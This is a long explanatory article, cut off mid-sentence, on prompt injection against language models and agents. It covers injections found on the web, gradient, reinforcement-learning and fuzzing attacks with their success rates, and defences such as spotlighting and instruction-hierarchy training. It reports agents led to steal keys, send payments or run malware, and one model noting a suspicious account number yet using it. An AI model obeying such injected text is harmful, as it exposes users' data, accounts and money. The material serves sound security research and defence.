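In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for phrases common in injections, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections were largely pranks, instructions on how to summarise a page, attempts to get a business recommended, and efforts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to send them to a page that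 never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several would have deleted the files on a user's machine if an agent had followed them.

Google's detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of pages, so the increase could be a few dozen or many thousands. It found no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025, and attributed most of the malicious examples to individuals experimenting or joking.

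The archive omits most social media and all private email. The search also began with stock phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid. It would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned an AI. Such a search finds crude injections most easily, so it provides only weak evidence that skilled attackers are rare.

Forcepoint published its own examples in the same week. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes a page that gave agents a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and instructions for completing the payment. Another page used hidden metadata to steer payments towards a donation link. Another of the ten asked for a poem about corn, which Google would presumably have classed as a prank. Sewani thinks that templates shared across several sites point to organised tooling, which is possible, but people copying one another's examples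 would produce the same pattern. Neither company identified an agent that had made a payment, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Other companies have found more obviously criminal attempts. *Fooling AI Agents* describes a fraudulent advert for "military glasses" that Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found in December 2025. The page contained hidden text meant to convince AI reviewers that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 knew of no working ad checker that such a trick had fooled. In July 2026 Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two live campaigns, a payment scam and a site imitating a cryptocurrency platform. The payment scam used convincing documentation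 for a fake Python library to attract coding assistants, according to *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026).

By then criminals could also buy tools that generate injections in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint found sellers offering them by subscription from about $150 a month. It had not yet seen large-scale use, and speculated that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. That could change as agents gain access to more of what criminals want. In a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo, which TechRadar cites, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

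TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that in autumn 2026 the firm Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder on a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for agents to install a malicious package and send away session tokens, which give access to accounts without a password. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. It could not determine how the file had arrived, but assumes that a compromised website made the browser download it. The researchers reproduced the attack on both Codex and Claude Code. They do not expect a patch, because both agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md. They advise people not to start an agent in a folder where websites can leave files.

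## What are adversarial inputs, and how are they computed?

An adversarial input is an input that somebody has chosen or computed to make a model fail. The thief who practises on his own subscription can have a program search for text that works instead of writing every attempt himself. Researchers were computing adversarial inputs for malware detectors and image classifiers about ten years before anyone connected a language model to a mailbox.

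### Small changes to files and pictures

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), set out the attacker's problem for a program that detects malicious files. The detector computes a score g(x) for a file x and lets the file through if the score is below zero. The attacker starts with a malicious file x₀ and looks for the x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

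where d measures how much he has changed. He needs the limit because a spammer who alters too many words no longer has an advert. To find x, he computes the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a slight change in each part of the input. He takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, then repeats. A score just below zero would get the file through, but the detector's owner could undo that by moving the threshold slightly, so the attacker pushes the score as low as he can. If he can't see inside the detector, he can train an imitation on its answers and attack that.

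Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned the problem round for images. They fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that produces it. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, the problem is

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the size of the change r. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. On handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hard to read still left 51% correctly classified. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large left none. The altered digits also fooled other networks, between 2% and 87% of the time depending on the pair.

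*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper, accounts for this with simple arithmetic. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε moves every one of them in the direction that raises the score, which then rises by

ε × (number of values) × (average size of a weight)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, an attacker can raise the score by 5.9 by changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015. The paper argues that neural networks are close enough to weighted sums for the same method to work. A single step along the sign of the gradient made one digit classifier misread 89.4% of the altered digits.

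Researchers proposed defences, and others kept breaking them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting altered images, and defeated all ten by choosing a suitable quantity to minimise for each. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless, so that the attacker's search got stuck. The fooling inputs still existed, and the researchers developed ways around each version of the technique. When a search finds no fooling input, the reason may therefore be only that the search was weak.

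### Swapping tokens

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as he can a pixel's brightness, because a prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary with nothing in between. He can still use the gradient to choose which replacements to try, since it gives a rough estimate of the effect of putting another token in a given position. The estimate is based on tiny changes and a swap is a large one, so he has to check it by running the model. Biggio and colleagues had already proposed using the gradient this way for inputs that can change only in discrete steps.

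The best-known method of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used it for jailbreaks. GCG adds a suffix to a forbidden request and adjusts it to minimise

loss = −log p(target | request + suffix)

The target is an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, because a model that begins this way usually goes on to comply. The researchers chose this over a complete harmful answer, since many different answers would do, and over "Sure" alone, since a suffix could produce that by asking for a joke instead.

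Each step of the search has three parts:

1. For each of the 20 tokens in the suffix, use the gradient to list the 256 replacements that look most likely to lower the loss.
2. Pick 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random and run the model on each resulting prompt.
3. Keep the swap with the lowest loss.

The search takes 500 steps, so finding a 20-token suffix requires 256,000 runs of the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite this as an example of how much computation such attacks need, and call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable".

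GCG worked well on the small open models of 2023. One suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests succeeded on 98 of 100 new ones with Vicuna-7B, and on 84 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes computed on open models also worked on commercial models that the researchers could only query. When they tried several suffixes per request, at least one succeeded for 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why the suffixes transferred much better to the GPT models than to Claude 2. Running the search for longer could make transfer worse, because the suffix overfitted to the models it was optimised on.

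Adversarial images are easier to compute than adversarial text, because a model that accepts pictures turns pixels into vectors by smooth arithmetic. An attacker can therefore adjust the pixels of an attached photograph much as Szegedy and colleagues did, with the opening of an answer as the target instead of a label. Zou and colleagues note that earlier attacks on such models often needed to specify only the first token of the answer. The attacker still needs the model's weights, or a similar model to practise on, and his changes must still work after any resizing of the image before it reaches the model.

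A suffix from GCG looks like gibberish and would make a human reader suspicious, but attackers can hide computed suffixes from people, as they do with handwritten injections.

### From chatbots to agents

An attack on an agent has to produce the right tool call with the right arguments, not just a forbidden answer. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested how well the automated methods do this. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. In each setting they combined five user tasks with four attacker goals, for a total of 80 pairs. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the simulated environment as the attacker wanted, for example by moving money.

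The researchers compared GCG with TAP, a tree search in which one language model rewrites injections and another scores the agent's reaction. They ran each method four times per pair and tried each injection six times. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and TAP in 44.6%, although TAP had no access to the model's weights. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per run compared with 1.5 for GCG.

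The gradient seems to have contributed little. In two of the four settings, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's candidate tokens with random ones and kept the rest of GCG unchanged. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the original in about 25%. GCG's progress must have come mostly from trying many swaps and keeping the best.

Agents also limit where gradients can be used. A gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, which requires smooth arithmetic at every step between the two. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*, an agent's tool calls interrupt this arithmetic, so nobody can compute a gradient through them. If a change in the thief's email makes the mail assistant search for a different plumber, an entirely different web page enters the context. Hofer and colleagues could still apply GCG within one run of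 the model. They optimised for a sentence announcing the attacker's action, such as "I will delete all files in the directory", and left the model to produce the tool call.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP succeeded in 4.5% of attempts with injections tailored to each pair, and in 4.7% with a reusable wrapper that could go around any goal. But the wrapper succeeded at least once in four runs on 30% of the pairs. Strings that GCG computed on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 22–36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 7.7%.

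The wording that worked also differed. Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that posed as an urgent order from an administrator. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders, but it was more easily fooled by payment details in what looked like a normal invoice, or by a harmful step presented as necessary for the user's task. In one case it remarked that the account number looked odd and still worked it into its plan. (The attacking models had scruples of their own to overcome: some wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them.)

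### Attackers that learn from success and failure

Hofer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which needs no gradient through the target. The attacker trains a language model to write injections, using only whether each one worked. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) call their version RL-Hammer, in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. The attacking model receives a goal, such as getting an agent to unlock a front door, and writes eight injections. Ordinary code places each one in a tool result and runs the target. The reward r is 1 if the target makes the right call with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise. The code then compares each attempt with the other seven by computing its advantage:

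A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For a group of eight, the numbers are:

| Successes | Mean | Standard deviation | A for a success | A for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

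A tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero. A rare success strongly affects the attacker's training, but a group in which every injection fails provides no training signal. If one injection in a thousand works, more than 99% of groups contain no success.

RL-Hammer gets around this by training against an easy target and a robust one together, with partial credit when an attack works on only one of them. On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests single decisions by an agent, it succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, while handwritten injections succeeded in at most 3% and 0%. The GPT-5 figure is far higher than TAP's, but the two are hard to compare because AgentDojo requires an attack to work over a whole task.

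In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in the basic method. After a few lucky successes, the attacking model repeats them almost word for word and stops exploring. PISmith rewards variety when successes are scarce and gives those successes extra weight. Against a small Llama model that Meta had trained to resist injection, 87% of PISmith's single attempts succeeded, averaged over 13 benchmarks, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for the basic method.

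In September 2026, *Climbing the Hill*, by Yin, Jin and colleagues, reported that neither method achieved a single success against two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with 560 test cases. They then trained one attacker on GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra in turn, so that it could already beat each new target occasionally. With ten attempts per test case, this attacker succeeded at least once in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The choice of first target made a large difference. An attacker trained on GPT-5-nano and then Luna succeeded in 87.5% of cases on Luna, but one that started with the weaker GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 1.4%. The earlier scores of zero were therefore another example of a weak search making a model look safe.

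The finished attacker also succeeded in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6 Luna, which it had never trained against, and had some success on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and other developers' models. Its attacks seem to carry over to new models better than Hofer and colleagues found GCG's did. This is probably because GCG produces strings fitted to one model's quirks, while a trained attacker writes a new injection in readable, persuasive language for each task.

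Even strong attackers of this kind can produce a narrow range of attacks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded theirs for variety, it changed capitalization or added irrelevant sentences but kept the same approach. RL-Hammer and PISmith both repeatedly reworded one successful strategy, according to He and colleagues. A developer who runs one of these attackers and fixes everything it finds may have removed only one vulnerability.

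## How does fuzzing work on a language model or an agent?

Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs. Modern fuzzers keep any input that makes the program do something new, even if nothing breaks, and build further inputs from it. This method helps when a search keeps rewording one attack that works, as happened in RL-Hammer and PISmith.

### From line noise to branch coverage

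In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace fuzzing to a storm, when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. The rain added stray characters to what he typed, and he was surprised that they crashed programs. The three then wrote a program called fuzz, which produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard Unix utilities. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the version of Unix. One of the bugs came from the same programming practice as a security hole that the Internet worm of 1988 had used.

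The researchers did not check whether a program that exited normally had produced the right output, so they did not need a description of what each program should do. In a 1995 follow-up, *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues found that every system they compared had become noticeably more reliable, but that failure rates were still significant.

Random input rarely gets far into a program. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. A random file passes with a probability of 1 in 256⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. If the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes it run a new branch of code. A fuzzer that records which branches run can keep a file that reaches a new one and mutate it further. If it changes one random byte of a 100-byte file on each try, it would get all four right after about 100,000 tries on average.

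AFL, a widely used fuzzer, inserts a little code into the program to record which branches each input reaches. *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) calls this greybox approach the dominant one. It lies between black-box fuzzing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and white-box fuzzing, which analyses the program to explore its paths systematically.

Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, describe the parts of a greybox fuzzer. Researchers have had to replace several of them for language models:

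| Part | Ordinary program | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seed corpus: the starting inputs | Valid files | Known attack texts |
| Scheduler: picks the next seed and how often to mutate it | Favours seeds that reached new branches | Favours seeds that succeeded or caused new behaviour |
| Mutator | Flips bits, copies blocks | Another model rewrites the text |
| Feedback | Branches reached | A judge's verdict, tool calls or values inside the model |
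| Oracle: decides whether a run failed | A crash or a hang | A judge, or a check of what the agent did |

The mutator has to change because random edits mostly spoil text. Flipping a single bit can turn "forward" into "fopward", which doesn't make an email more persuasive. Branch coverage is harder to replace. A new branch in an ordinary program usually means new behaviour, but a language model performs the same arithmetic on every text. Measuring coverage of the code around the model doesn't help much either. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, runs the same code whether the model chooses to read a file or write one. There is also no crash to detect, since a jailbroken model returns a fluent answer like any other, and somebody has to judge whether it is harmful.

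### GPTFuzzer

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies the whole fuzzing procedure to jailbreaks. Its seeds are 77 templates that people had posted online, each a scenario with a gap for a forbidden question. In each round, GPTFuzzer picks a template, has ChatGPT rewrite it, fills the gap with a question and sends the result to the target model. A judge model labels the answer, and the new template joins the seed pool only if the attack succeeded.

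ChatGPT can write a new scenario in the same style as an existing template, merge two templates, add text to the beginning of a template, shorten it or rephrase it. Merging comes from genetic search, which keeps a population of candidates, combines and mutates the best ones, and discards the rest.

The scheduler has to divide its tries between templates that have done well and templates it has hardly tested. A standard rule for this, UCB1, gives each template the score

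mean success + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of tries so far and n is the number spent on this template. Suppose template A has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and template B in 1 of 2, so that N is 12:

- A: 0.6 + √(2 × 2.485 / 10) = 1.30
- B: 0.5 + √(2 × 2.485 / 2) = 2.08

The fuzzer picks B despite its lower average, because two tries are weak evidence. If B then fails three times in a row, its score falls to 1.24 while A's rises to 1.34, and the fuzzer returns to A. (GPTFuzzer's version divides by n + 1 and multiplies the second term by an adjustable constant.)

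The rule mostly selected descendants of a few early successes. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a tree, with each new one below the template it came from. The search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the best score. It normally continues until it reaches a template with no descendants, but sometimes stops earlier so that an older template can be used again. A success raises the averages of all the templates above it, but by less when the line of descent is long.

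Llama-2-7B-Chat was the hardest of three targets. The best human-written template worked on 20% of 100 questions, and the best one from GPTFuzzer worked on 60%. Replacing GPTFuzzer's tree-based template selection with plain UCB lowered the result to 55%, and random selection lowered it to 37%. With tree-based selection but only one kind of rewriting, the best result was 47%, from merging templates.

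All 77 original templates had failed on 46 of the questions. Starting from the five best templates, GPTFuzzer found a jailbreak for all 46, with an average of 22 queries each. Starting only from templates that had failed on every question, it still found jailbreaks for 21 of the 46 within 500 queries each. A few edits may therefore turn a template that a model reliably refuses into one that works.

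AFL keeps an input that reaches new code even if nothing crashes, but GPTFuzzer discards every template that fails. It therefore has very little to guide its search when a model refuses almost everything. Later fuzzers have tried to get more information out of each failure.

### Fuzzing a whole agent

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to indirect injection. The attacker can use the agent like any customer and check afterwards whether an attack worked, for example by looking in the mailbox that should receive the stolen data, but learns nothing else about the run. AgentVigil uses the same five kinds of rewriting as GPTFuzzer and applies UCB1 to a tree. It tests each template on many combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and gives a bonus to templates that succeed where earlier ones failed.

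The researchers tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo with an agent that ran o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. The benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of 142 test cases, and AgentVigil reached 71% after ten rounds. Its starting templates, collected from published attacks and other sources, already reached 63%, so fuzzing added only eight of the 33 percentage points gained over the handwritten attacks. When the researchers started from the benchmark's own attacks instead, progress stopped after about four rounds.

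Fuzzing helped more on VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that browse websites. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 36% of the time when handwritten, 54% with the starting templates and 70% after fuzzing, although the paper reports 60% for the five best templates.

The five best templates from the AgentDojo run also succeeded in 65% of 173 new test cases on o3-mini, but they did not transfer well to every model. On the original cases, they succeeded as often as the handwritten attacks on GPT-4o (22%) but less often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3%, compared with 12% for the handwritten attacks).

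VeriGrey guides its fuzzing by the agent's tool calls as well as by whether an attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues wrapped each tool in code that records every call and its arguments, and the sequence of calls takes the place of branch coverage. Suppose the mail assistant has so far always searched the mailbox and then written its summary. A new injection makes it search the mailbox, run a web search and stop. The attack fails because the assistant sends no mail, but VeriGrey keeps the injection and schedules three mutations of it: one for the new tool, one for the new step between tools and one for the new sequence as a whole.

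Zhang and colleagues also changed the mutator. It receives the failed injection, the tool calls that followed and a guess at the user's task, then rewrites the injection so that the attacker's goal looks like a necessary step in that task.

AgentVigil's code was not available, so the researchers wrote their own black-box fuzzer for comparison. Each fuzzer could run the agent up to 100 times for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They then measured the average share of attacker goals that succeeded at least once:

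| Model in the agent | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

On GPT-4.1, the mutator had the largest effect on VeriGrey's success rate. The rate was 44.0% when the mutator no longer linked the two tasks, and 59.6% when VeriGrey ignored feedback from the tool calls. That feedback helped more on hard goals, which typically take more steps, than on easier ones. Without it, success on the hard goals fell from 43.3% to 21.6%.

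In a test on Gemini CLI, feedback helped VeriGrey achieve one such goal, stealing the keys that give access to other machines. The agent twice accepted the injection but failed to carry it out. Each failed attempt used a new command, so VeriGrey built on it until an attempt worked. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals on Gemini CLI, compared with six for the black-box fuzzer.

Zhang and colleagues also took ten malicious skills from the public registry of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. Only one of the ten worked in its original form. After VeriGrey mutated them, with at most 20 runs for each, eight worked when OpenClaw used GPT-5.2, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and all ten with Kimi K2.5.

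### Internal signals and chat templates

A tester who has the model's weights can estimate how close a failed jailbreak came to working. Xu and colleagues' NeuronFuzz identifies values inside the model that consistently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and combines them into an alarm score between 0 and 1. It then uses gradients to find the words in a template that affect the score most, and a small language model to suggest replacements. This saves time because the fuzzer can compare two candidates without waiting for the target to generate an answer.

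Jailbreak attempts with lower alarm scores seem to succeed more often. For each of three models, Xu and colleagues sorted 4,000 attempts into ten groups by score. Groups with lower scores almost always contained more successes, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98. NeuronFuzz was tested on five open models with 100 harmful questions and found jailbreaks for 76–100% of them, depending on the model.

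*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mutates the chat template, the markers and fixed text that software puts around each turn. One mutation writes the opening of the model's answer, whereas GCG tries to get the model to write that opening itself. The researchers also ask the model ordinary questions to check that a mutation hasn't simply broken it.

On twelve open models, TemplateFuzz succeeded on an average of 98.2% of harmful requests, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 1.1%. This assumes a very powerful attacker, because anyone who can edit the template already runs the model or controls the software that does. On five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, TemplateFuzz could only imitate the altered template inside a prompt, and it succeeded on an average of 90% of harmful requests.

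### The ordinary code around the model

Some of an agent's vulnerabilities are ordinary programming errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found one in the document search tool of a popular open-source agent. If the search text contained a certain keyword, the tool passed part of that text to eval, a Python function that runs its input as code. A user could therefore include a small program in a search request. The model chose the search tool and copied the text into the call, as it would for any search, and the server ran the program.

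AgentFuzz works backwards from the places where an agent's code runs commands or queries a database, tracing the chains of function calls that lead there. A language model reads the function names in each chain, which usually describe what the functions do, and writes a request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz then runs the agent and favours requests that get closer to the command or query. It can change what a request asks for, so that the agent picks another tool, or change only the part that ends up in the tool's argument.

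AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all exploitable, in 14 of the 20 widely used open-source agents it tested. Its precision was 33 times that of LLMSmith, an earlier tool that analyses an agent's code without running it. Developers can repair this kind of error much as they repair SQL injection, by making sure that such a function never receives the model's output as code.

Other researchers have looked for different faults. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 vulnerabilities, across 16 of 20 agents, that let a request exhaust the machine's resources. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for attacks in which one tool brings in the attacker's text and another acts on it. It found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agents, and 83% of the vulnerabilities took more than one tool to exploit.

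### Judges, duplicates and clean runs

A fuzzer's results are only as reliable as the oracle that judges them. Yu and colleagues trained their judge on hand-labelled ChatGPT answers to 7,700 prompts. It detected 94.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the other answers. OpenAI's moderation service detected only 12.7% of the jailbreaks, perhaps because harmful advice often contains no offensive words.

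Even the better judge would report mostly false jailbreaks on a robust model. When Xu and colleagues tried existing templates on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, only 0.35% of attempts succeeded. Suppose a fuzzer sends 10,000 prompts to this model and 35 succeed. A judge with the same error rates would report about 33 real jailbreaks and 270 false ones. If the fuzzer then mutated all of these prompts, it would mostly be searching for answers that the judge misclassifies. Xu and colleagues use two judge models and ask people to decide when the judges disagree. Success is often easier to check for agents, because ordinary code can detect whether the money moved.

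Duplicates are also harder to recognise. Engineers can group crashes by the faulty line of code, but jailbreaks that work for the same reason have no such line in common. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their generated templates often share expressions and structures. Blocking one template may not remove the weakness behind it. After an update to ChatGPT stopped one known template, the researchers got it working again by adding text to the beginning.

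A measure of coverage would be more useful if it predicted how many failures remained. For image classifiers, researchers tried neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. Finer versions divide each unit's range of values into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes these measures and reports that coverage had little to do with how robust a model was. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) cites another study in which aiming for higher coverage produced fewer useful test inputs.

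Coverage-driven methods may still find different defects from gradient-based ones. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that gradient-based methods find more defects, but retraining a model on the examples they produced did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found. The evidence for tool-call sequences is more encouraging, since they helped VeriGrey find attacks on GPT-4.1. That experiment did not test whether an agent is safer after a fuzzer has covered many sequences without a successful attack.

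A fuzzing run that finds no failures is evidence only about the kind of inputs it tried. If 3,000 independent random inputs cause no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs of that kind would fail, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Another fuzzer will produce different kinds of inputs and may find failures the first one missed. In a test on 20 known vulnerabilities in ordinary software, three older fuzzers triggered five or six each, while the one introduced in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025) triggered 17. Although OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects, *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports 41 previously unknown ones in 19 of those projects.

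The differences can be even larger for language models. On GPT-OSS-20B, neither 64 existing templates nor GCG produced a jailbreak for any of Xu and colleagues' 100 questions. LLM-Fuzzer, which uses the same tree search as GPTFuzzer, found jailbreaks for 48 of the questions, and NeuronFuzz found them for 96.

A weak fuzzer can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call. On a subset of AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, it cut the black-box fuzzer's success from 41.2% to 17.4% of attacker goals, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A developer who had used only the black-box fuzzer would have concluded that the defence stopped more than half of the attacks.

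## Can models be trained, or inputs filtered, to resist injection?

Model-level defences rely on a model's own judgement. Developers prompt the model to distrust some text, train it to do so, or have a second model look for injections. One of the simplest defences is to repeat the user's request after every tool call, though this made little difference to VeriGrey's results. None of these defences offers the certainty of a parameterised query, but several make static attacks succeed much less often.

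### Marking and repeating text

Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, and in each the system prompt explains the change to the model. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so an email might read "Your^invoice^is^attached". Encoding converts the whole text into a scheme such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

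The Microsoft researchers used 1,000 documents containing injections that told the model to forget its instructions and print a keyword. Without a defence, roughly 50–60% of these attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents. Delimiters about halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But an attacker who knows the system prompt can add a closing delimiter, and encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks. The test also covered only variations on one simple attack.

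Google later tried a version on Gemini that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injection. The markers may therefore have kept the model from recognising the instruction, rather than helped it identify the text as coming from a third party.

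Sandwiching, which means repeating the user's request, has had mixed results. In tests by He and colleagues, it roughly halved the success rate of static attacks on Qwen3-4B. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, in a simulated bank. There, sandwiching raised the attack success rate by about one percentage point, from 82%.

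### Training a priority among sources

The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of instruction sources that developers train a model to follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if the instruction is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't proceed without following it.

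The OpenAI researchers generated two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this improved robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. For simplicity, the researchers treated every instruction in a tool result as one to ignore, which would be wrong if the owner had told the model to "deal with whatever my sister needs".

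Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Each source, in the order system, developer, user, tool, allows some set of responses Cᵢ, and the acceptable set becomes

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response remains, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the developer forbids writing to strangers, an email's request to do so leaves no acceptable response, so the model should ignore it. But suppose the developer has set no such rule and the owner has only asked for a summary. A response could both summarise her mail and forward the bank letters, so the rule read literally would allow the thief's instruction. The model has to understand that a request for a summary doesn't authorise anything else. (Wallace and colleagues deal with this by telling models to ignore unrelated instructions too.)

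Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, that a short program could grade. A second model, without safety training, repeatedly revised its attacks against the current version. The trained model resisted every attack in an internal, static set of prompt injections, up from 44% before training. On a public benchmark the gain was smaller, from 88% to 91%. Paid human attackers, who could refine their attempts, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The trained model scored slightly lower on a measure designed to reflect users' style preferences.

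Hierarchy training does not always work this well. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B also received it, but five kinds of static attack still succeeded against the model in an average of 47% of He and colleagues' test cases.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses five ranks of instructions and penalises violations of top-ranked instructions more heavily. But a model that trusts highly ranked text is easier to exploit if software gives that rank to the wrong text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement, and cites ChatInject, an attack that forges the markers of a more trusted source inside a tool result.

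### Fine-tuning on separate channels

*StruQ* (2024) uses ordinary code to put the request and the data into separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved tokens. The code deletes these tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions only in the first part. This defence stopped a wide range of handwritten attacks but was still vulnerable to optimised ones.

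*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separate parts but changes the training. Each example pairs a good answer y₊, which does what the user asked, with a bad answer y₋, which obeys the injection. Training then minimises

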